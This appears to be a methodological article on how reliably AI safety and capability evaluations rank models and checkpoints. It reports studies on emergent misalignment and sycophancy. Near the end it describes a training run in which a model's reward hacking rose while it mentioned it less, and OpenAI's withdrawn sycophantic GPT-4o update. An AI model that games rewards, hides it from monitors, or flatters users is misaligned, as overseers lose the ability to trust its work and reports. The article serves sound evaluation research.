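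Spreading tasks out can also save money. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost an estimated $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. The researchers also drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from the full set, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws.

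The gain from pooling depends on which benchmarks are included. CORE-Bench Hard separated the models best, so removing it reduced the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark. Pooling also changes what the ranking measures, from a model's skill at one kind of work to its skill across many kinds. A company that only needs an agent to browse websites may not want the pooled ranking, however reliable it is.

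### The evidence from behavioral tests

The leaderboard benchmarks measure capability, so applying these results to dispositions is an inference. The same formula applies, but the variances may differ in size. PropensityBench, the test with a forbidden tool, is encouraging. Scores from one kind of tool name already had a reliability of roughly 0.81, and averaging over both kinds would raise it to about 0.89.

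Nobody seems to have published a full analysis of this kind for a single probe of sycophancy, deception or power-seeking. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) came closest, with 60,112 scored replies from six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. A ranking based on the average of all four benchmarks had a reliability of 0.25.

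The 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.88, so the data barely narrow it down. One model had no usable sycophancy results, so this calculation used only five models. The published estimates imply a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points for the models' true averages and about 4.5 for the error.

Most of the error came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight setups would raise the reliability only to 0.51. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the estimate for the original design rises to 0.58, though its interval is almost as wide. This makes sense if sycophancy and social bias are largely separate dispositions, because a ranking based on their average would then measure little. The low reliability is therefore a stronger argument against a single safety score than against a sycophancy probe used by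 itself. Pooling benchmarks works when they measure something in common, as the agent benchmarks apparently do.

The setup also affected sycophancy scores. One scaffold splits a question into parts, has separate calls to the model work on them, and combines the results. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's measured sycophancy by 16.8 points and lowered Llama 4's by 18.8 points. But the scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts, so the models were often answering a different kind of question. In a related experiment, changing both the question format and the scoring method changed the average sycophancy score by about 20 points.

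When another model plays the user in a test, that model, called the auditor, is a further facet. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian safety test run with every allowed combination of tested model, auditor and judge. The tested model accounted for the most variation, with an effect size of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These effect sizes are not reliabilities and don't add up to 1.

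Some of the tested models were copies that the researchers had altered to stop refusing harmful requests, which makes models easier to tell apart. The results were similar without these copies, but the remaining models ranged from 4 to 35 billion parameters, a wider range than a buyer's shortlist usually has. Gautam and colleagues conclude that judges mostly disagree about how high the scores should be overall, while auditors can change how the models compare with each other. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore probably add a second auditor before a second judge. The study used the same eight scenarios throughout, so it can't estimate how much error comes from the choice of scenarios.

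Framing is a plausible source of error in power-seeking tests. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) sorts the 76 tasks of one such test, InstrumentalEval, into 41 with a harmful framing and 35 with a neutral one. It then calculates how much of the variation in a checkpoint's scores the framing explains. If framing explained a large share, that would show that it affects behavior, but not that it changes how models rank.

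### Scenarios at the floor or ceiling

The pilot may show that M is the problem because the models barely differ on the probe, often because many scenarios give nearly every model the lowest or highest possible score.

In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, 94% of the truthfulness scores were at the floor of the scale, so any differences between models had to come from the other 6%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of six safety benchmarks, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models replied safely to more than 95% of the prompts in a collection from Anthropic.

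Dropping scenarios on which every model behaves identically doesn't change the ranking. If no model ever flatters the user in 40 of 100 scenarios, removing those 40 raises each model's average flattery rate by two thirds but keeps the models in the same order. The evaluator can then collect more replies on scenarios where models differ, without increasing the total.

The new rates no longer describe how often models misbehave across the original range of situations, and the evaluator can no longer notice a future model that fails a scenario that all the others passed. It makes sense to keep a small set of these scenarios outside the ranking, especially if failing one would be serious.

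Statistical rescaling can make a ceiling look less severe than it is. Spagliardi and colleagues converted the safety rates of 67 models to a scale that stretches differences near 100%, which spread the models out widely. Two models with rates of 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart on the new scale. But the raw scores already separated those two clearly, since on 1,000 prompts one model gave 43 unsafe replies and the other gave one. When two models give one and three unsafe replies, the raw scores are too close to show which is safer, and rescaling them adds no evidence.

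### Choosing scenarios that separate models

Among the scenarios that remain, some separate models much better than others. Item response theory estimates this from the models' replies. In its usual form for yes-or-no outcomes, the chance that a model shows the behavior in a scenario is:

chance = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's position on the disposition. The scenario's difficulty, b, is the position at which a model shows the behavior half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of the behavior changes around that point. Suppose two models are one unit apart, with b halfway between them. If a is 2, they show the behavior 27% and 73% of the time. If a is 0.5, the rates are 44% and 56%, so the scenario distinguishes the models much less well.

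The information that one reply provides about θ is:

information = a² × chance × (1 − chance)

Doubling the discrimination therefore quadruples the information. With the same discrimination, one reply in a scenario where the model misbehaves half the time gives about as much information as five replies where it misbehaves 95% of the time, or about 25 where it misbehaves 99% of the time.

Selecting scenarios on these estimates can save a lot of testing. From eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three tests of 25 items each and tried them on models that had played no part in the selection. The rankings were compared with those from the full benchmarks:

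| Test | 25 selected items | 25 random items |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.89 | 0.87 |

(Rank correlations with the full benchmarks.)

Selection helped a lot for truthfulness but only slightly for the other two. The researchers also tried adaptive testing, in which each reply determines which item the model gets next. Ten adaptive items reproduced the rankings of three benchmarks with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. But by 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can collect a few hundred replies per model may gain little from item selection.

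These correlations show how well a short test reproduces the results of a long one. If the long test uses a single wording and has a reliability of 0.39, a short version that reproduces its ranking perfectly is no more reliable.

Selecting the items that appear to separate models best is also likely to pick some that do so only by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting their models into two halves. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept, on average, only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark and 38% on another. Statistical priors that discourage extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

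That study had up to 192 models. An evaluator with only eight will find many scenarios that separate them by chance, so the evaluator should choose scenarios with one set of models and check them with another. The second set should resemble the models in the final ranking. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that item response theory doesn't automatically make scores comparable across populations, because items may work differently in different groups. In Anand's data, questions chosen to separate 42 systems barely separated the ten leading models.

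### How selection can change the disposition

A more serious problem is that the selected scenarios may measure something other than the intended trait. Suppose half of a sycophancy probe consists of personal advice and half of false mathematical statements. Models may differ more on the mathematics because some of them can't spot the errors. A procedure that keeps the most discriminating scenarios will then keep mostly mathematics, and the probe will rank models largely by mathematical ability. It may become more reliable while becoming a less valid measure of sycophancy.

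Weighting items can have a similar effect without removing any. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) ranks 4,272 models and gives more weight to items that discriminate well. Some models ranked lower than they did by plain average because their earlier positions depended on unusual success on items that discriminate less well. The new ranking may be a better measure of general ability, but someone who cares about those items would disagree.

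Quotas reduce the risk. Spagliardi and colleagues tried selecting items in turn from four difficulty bands, so that the short test covers the whole range. For a behavioral probe, quotas by topic and type of pressure seem at least as important. The evaluator can also check whether scores on the selected scenarios correlate more strongly with general capability than scores on the original set did.

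Ordinary item response theory is also limited for measuring dispositions because it assumes that moving up the scale always makes the scored outcome more likely. This suits mathematical ability, but a model can fail by being either too agreeable or too contrary. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives each item a range within which a model should succeed, with failure likely on either side. The assumption is a problem for probes that score whether a model agrees the "right" amount, but not for those that record only flattery.

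### Recalibrating the task

Recalibration changes the task so that individuals differ more, whereas selecting scenarios can only use the differences they already bring out. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023), Kucina and colleagues modified tasks such as the Stroop and flanker to give people more reason to process the conflicting information, for example by sometimes asking about it after the first response. A modified flanker task and a combination of two other tasks measured individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials.

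The equivalent for an AI probe is usually to adjust the pressure until most models are neither near 0% nor near 100%. Suppose two models flatter the user in 2% and 5% of mild scenarios. With 100 scenarios each, the gap is about 1.2 standard errors. If stronger pressure multiplies both models' odds of flattering by 30, their rates become 38% and 61%, and the gap grows to about 3.4 standard errors with the same number of replies.

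This example assumes that pressure affects both models equally. Real models often react differently. In PropensityBench, one of the best-behaved models without pressure became one of the worst under it. The recalibrated probe ranks behavior under strong pressure, which may not match the order in ordinary use. Including several levels of pressure requires more testing but shows whether the order holds. The evaluator should also choose the levels using a varied set of models instead of tuning them to one.

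Models with known differences can help test the new version. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes using system prompts to shift a model to levels from −3 to +3 on a disposition. A probe that can't put these prompted models in the right order is unlikely to rank models that are more similar. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an instruction to flatter users may produce a much cruder difference than two companies' training does.

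### Partial pooling

Once the scores are in, partial pooling can improve the estimates without any new data. This is the adjustment that hierarchical models make to people's scores, moving the noisier ones further toward the group average:

adjusted score = group average + reliability of that score × (score − group average)

Suppose the average flattery rate is 30% and the models' true rates have a variance of 25. Model A scores 45% on a short test with an error variance of 100, so its reliability is 25 / 125 = 0.20 and its adjusted rate is 33%. Model B scores 40% on a long test with an error variance of 4, so its reliability is 25 / 29 = 0.86 and its adjusted rate is 38.6%. The adjusted ranking puts B above A because much of A's high score is probably luck.

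Partial pooling can reorder models only when some scores are noisier than others, so it matters most for leaderboards where some models have far more results than the rest. Hardy and colleagues compared their model estimates with four outside benchmarks, after removing data that overlapped with those benchmarks. The average rank agreement (Kendall's tau) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the leaderboard scores.

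Each of those comparisons involved only 6 to 20 models, and none showed a clear advantage on its own. The analysis also adjusted for which tasks and scaffolds each model happened to get, so partial pooling may explain only part of the observed advantage.

The adjustment is most misleading for unusual models. A new model that actually flatters users 60% of the time will look much closer to average until it has enough results. In a safety decision, this could lead people to overlook a model that needs attention. Reports should therefore show the raw score and its error next to the adjusted score. The choice of group also matters, because there may be no good reason to adjust a small research model and a leading chatbot toward the same average.

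### Rank intervals

A numbered list suggests that third place differs from fourth, even when the data can't separate them. A rank interval shows the places a model could plausibly occupy. One way to calculate it is to redraw the scenarios and wordings at random with replacement, rank the models again, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the places a model receives across these repeats form its interval.

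The intervals can be wide. In the earlier example with 50 scenarios in ten wordings, the reliability was 0.77, yet a model in the middle of a group of ten would have an interval running roughly from second place to ninth. The models at the top and bottom would have narrower intervals. Hardy and colleagues also found that many neighboring models had close to an even chance of being in either order.

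An interval accounts only for variation in the conditions that the evaluator redraws. In the test with 500 scenarios and one wording, the total error has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, but redrawing only the scenarios would show a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the published intervals would be far too narrow.

Rank intervals also depend on which other models are in the list. Adding five near-copies of a model widens its rank interval even though its score is as precise as before. When choosing between two models, the probability that one truly scores higher is easier to use. The reversal rates Zhang calculated for pairs of models under different judge prompts serve a similar purpose. The drawback of all these methods is that they often show no clear winner, which may make a leaderboard less popular, though also more accurate.

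### A decision procedure

1. Write down the claim, the models it covers, and the smallest difference that would change the decision. List the conditions that could vary under the claim, such as scenarios, wordings, auditors and judges.
2. Run a pilot in which every model gets the same scenarios under at least a few versions of each important condition. Estimate the between-model variance and each source of error, with their uncertainty.
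3. If the models barely differ, look at the raw rates. When most are near 0% or 100%, recalibrate the task. When they are in the middle and the error is small, report that the models are too similar for the difference to matter.
4. If the models do differ, calculate the ceiling for each possible improvement. Add scenarios only if the choice of scenarios or the randomness in replies is the main limit. Otherwise, spend the money on more wordings, auditors or whatever else causes most of the error.
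5. If no affordable design is reliable enough, narrow the claim to one condition or report a profile. When models rank in unrelated orders under two kinds of pushback, for example, two separate rankings are more useful than their average.
6. Run the final test with fresh scenarios that played no part in the selection or calibration. Publish the scores with their error in points, and give rank intervals that reflect every condition the claim covers.

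## Comparing checkpoints of one model

Developers often have to choose between two versions of the same model, such as those before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Two versions usually have closer true scores than models from different developers, which makes them harder to rank. But two versions also tend to respond similarly to the same scenarios, so a developer can measure a small gap precisely by testing both on the same set.

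### Small gaps and shared scenarios

The earlier formula for two models that face the same scenarios applies here too, with a and b as the versions' scores:

Var(difference) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a,b)

Suppose two versions of a model each answer the same 100 scenarios ten times. The choice of scenarios contributes 8 squared percentage points to the variance of each score, and randomness in the replies contributes 0.8, for a total of 8.8. If the versions' true rates correlate at 0.95 across scenarios, the covariance is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. The variance of the difference between the scores is then 8.8 + 8.8 − 2 × 7.6 = 2.4, compared with 17.6 if each version had its own scenarios. A developer using separate scenarios would need about seven times as many for the same precision.

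If the true gap is only 2 points, sharing scenarios makes a big difference:

| Scenarios | Replies per scenario | Standard error of the gap (points) | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 10 | 4.2 | 68% |
| Different | 50 | 4.0 | 69% |
| Same | 10 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Same | 50 | 1.1 | 97% |

When both checkpoints are tested on the same scenarios, two thirds of the remaining error comes from randomness in the replies, so collecting more replies helps a lot. With the correlation of 0.75 used earlier for two different models, adding new scenarios would help more than collecting more replies.

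The 0.95 is an assumption, and it will be too high if fine-tuning changed behavior in some situations but not others. Calculating the gap scenario by scenario, as Miller recommends, would show whether it did.

A developer who picks the best of many checkpoints also has to allow for luck. If ten checkpoints had the same true rate, the lowest score would typically be about 1.7 points below the average, even if they were all tested on the same scenarios, with ten replies per scenario. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new scenarios removes this bias.

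### One checkpoint or a training recipe

Suppose the new checkpoint flatters users 4 points less often than the old one, and the standard error of the gap is 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the new checkpoint behaves differently, but much weaker evidence that the new training recipe (the data, reward and settings) reduces flattery, because running the same recipe again would produce a somewhat different model. This is partly because the random seed changes things like the order of the training examples.

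If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a researcher trains each recipe k times, then:

error variance for the recipes = 2 × 3² / k + error variance of the test

With one run of each recipe, the variance of the difference is 18 + 2.4 = 20.4, so the standard error is 4.5 points and a gap of 4 points could easily arise by chance. Even with a perfect test, the standard error would be 4.2 points. Training each recipe five times reduces it to 2.5 points or less.

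A company deciding which of two checkpoints to release doesn't need to train more models, because users will get one of those two. But if it plans to reuse the training recipe, it needs to test several training runs, as does a researcher who claims that some kind of training data causes flattery.

Heineman and colleagues measured this kind of variation on capability benchmarks. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different random starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also tended to vary more over the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). Developers usually save those checkpoints anyway, so they can find out which tests are likely to be sensitive to starting values and data order without training more models. The correlation doesn't show that the two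 kinds of variation are equally large, though, and the benchmarks covered knowledge, math and code, not dispositions.

Scores can move noticeably even late in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. When researchers averaged each model's score over its final checkpoints, small models predicted which of two text collections would produce the better large model in 71.3% of cases, up from 68.9%, based on an average of 30 benchmarks. Averaging checkpoints suits a claim about a training recipe, but a developer releasing one checkpoint should test that checkpoint.

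Heineman and colleagues improved predictions more by replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. On GSM8K math problems, this raised the share of correct predictions from 46% to 77%. A behavioral probe could compare the probabilities of a flattering reply and a frank one, which might reveal a shift too small to change many actual replies. But the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten replies may not reflect what it would write itself, so developers would still need to check the result against its actual replies.

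### Which models change most under fine-tuning

The best recent evidence on fine-tuned versions comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behavior elsewhere. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on other subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 versions. They tested each version for eight behaviors, including deception and sycophancy, and left out questions on the subject of the training data.

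Every version answered the same questions as the model it came from. The researchers then expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The apparent size of a change depends on the scale used to measure it. Llama-3.3-70B's deception rate rose by about 24 points on average and Gemma-4-31B's by only 12, but their shifts were nearly equal (0.446 and 0.425). Gemma started at 70%, so its rate had less room to rise.

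Domingues and colleagues ranked the eight original models by how much fine-tuning on each dataset shifted them. The rankings from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.80. The lowest correlation, between a math dataset and a medical one, was 0.33. Removing any single dataset left the overall ranking much the same, with a correlation of at least 0.905. So how easily fine-tuning misaligns a model seems to be a fairly stable property of that model. These rankings compare different models, however, and don't show which fine-tuned version of one model behaves worst.

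The datasets agree mostly on which models have the largest and smallest shifts. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but four models were between 0.197 and 0.236. If the top two and bottom two models always kept their places and the middle four were ordered randomly each time, the average correlation would still be 0.88. The result therefore doesn't show that the datasets rank the middle four consistently.

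Qwen3.8-27B's last place may also reflect the training method. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but they added none to an important part of the network in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Another method might have changed the model more.

The study includes only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so its published intervals leave out variation between seeds. If that variation had a standard deviation of 0.05 per result, the gap between two models, averaged over 13 datasets, would have a standard error of about 0.02. The published intervals separate Qwen3-8B from Gemma-3-12B, although the gap between them is 0.016, which is smaller than that error.

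Using a single seed matters less for the study's general conclusion. The researchers also trained versions on good replies, almost always to the same prompts. The average shift was −0.023 for these versions and 0.233 for those trained on bad replies. Luck in individual runs largely averages out over 104 comparisons, so the difference is strong evidence that the content of the replies caused the change. These averages don't show how much the result for one model and one dataset would change with another seed.

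A single overall score can also hide changes that matter when choosing between versions. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight open-ended questions. Versions trained on insecure code or bad math had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but their discrimination scores had shifted by 0.18 and their deception scores by 0.31. Among 1,317 pairs of versions with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Rates on the eight questions did correlate strongly with the overall size of the change (0.84). A developer could therefore use them to notice that fine-tuning had gone badly wrong, but not to tell which of two mildly affected versions was more deceptive.

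### The same replies under two rubrics

The measured difference between two versions can depend heavily on the definition of bad behavior. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and tested whether they also gave unsafe advice about other subjects, such as home repairs. They scored 547,156 replies under two rubrics. Their own rubric counted any potentially dangerous advice as unsafe, including advice that left out a necessary warning. The other, from the original research on emergent misalignment, counted only replies that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. They classified 25.4% of the replies as unsafe under the first rubric and 4.3% under the second.

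In 11 comparisons, the researchers set versions trained on bad medical advice against matching versions trained on good advice:

| Questions | Gap under their own rubric (points) | Gap under the other rubric (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 46.1 to 98.4 | 0 to 17.97 |
| Home repairs | 34.0 to 95.8 | −0.25 to 9.87 |

A developer using the first rubric would conclude that bad advice had made every version much more dangerous, but one using the second might find no difference in some cases. The first rubric classified 21.3% of the replies as unsafe when the second did not, while the reverse happened for only 0.14%. The second rubric was therefore mostly a stricter version of the first, and it scored many replies near the floor, where it couldn't separate versions well.

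Some comparisons between training methods held under both rubrics. Versions trained only in their first three layers carried unsafe behavior over to home repairs more strongly than versions trained only in their last three. A developer could reasonably trust the direction of that result, but should be careful about quoting the size of any gap without naming the rubric.

The study also gives some reason to expect rankings of versions to carry over from one subject to another. When training changed all the layers, versions that gave more unsafe medical advice also tended to give more unsafe advice on other subjects. After a standard transformation of the rates, the relationship was close to a straight line (R² of at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved versions along the same line. However, the researchers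 varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, so their versions differed much more than the last few candidates for a release usually do. With such a restricted range, the order of those candidates could be much less stable.

The relationship also depends on which layers training changes. For example, two versions might give equally bad medical advice, but the one trained only in its last layers might give safer advice about home repairs. The medical probe would not detect this difference.

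### When training changes what a score means

Comparing two checkpoints by their scores assumes that a score means the same thing for both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Training can violate this assumption, especially if the reward depends on the same signs of bad behavior that the test counts.

This happened in a small Google training run that was not part of any production model. Google analyzed the run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, as described in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, language related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

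If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, leaving 11 and 46 unmentioned. A test that counted admitted hacks would have favored the later checkpoint, even though that checkpoint hacked more.

In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. But this claim is about a training recipe and rests on very few runs, so the 61% may not be typical.

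The safer test is to look for hacks in the work itself. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, asks models to improve a program, which a script then times. The model can't edit the script, and an AI judge measures how often the model cheats in some other way. The team also uses AI judges to check models' reasoning and replies to 50,000 real user prompts for unwanted behavior, but warns that many of the flagged cases are probably false alarms.

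A judge's false alarms matter little if they are equally common for both checkpoints. Suppose the old checkpoint misbehaves in 3% of cases and the new one in 2%, and the judge wrongly flags 4% of the harmless cases. The measured rates are then 6.9% and 5.9%, which still ranks the checkpoints correctly. But if fine-tuning gives the new checkpoint a style that raises its false-alarm rate to 6%, its measured rate becomes 7.9% and the order reverses. People could detect this problem by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each checkpoint.

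Training can also change which replies get a score. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent replies, and the share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 percentage points on average when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. Comparing a fine-tuned version's remaining replies with all the original model's replies would lose some of the benefit of asking both versions the same questions, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only questions with scores for both versions. The order of the results did not change.

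### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers can also compare two versions on many measures and leave out the one that matters. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was noticeably more sycophantic. The company described its testing in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested abilities such as math and coding, checked for serious safety risks, and asked experienced staff to try the model. It had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The standard tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as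 emotional reliance.

With enough users, an A/B test can detect a very small difference in approval. But people may approve of a reply because it is useful or because it flatters them, so the favorable result couldn't show whether the model had become better or more sycophantic. The update's training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Because ratings influenced both the training and the test, they were a poor way to discover that the training had encouraged flattery.

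Some of the staff who tried the new version said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A sycophancy probe could have helped even if it ranked different developers' models poorly, because OpenAI only needed to know whether the new version flattered users more than the old one. With 100 shared scenarios and ten replies to each, as in the first example, a rise of 5 points would have been more than three standard errors.
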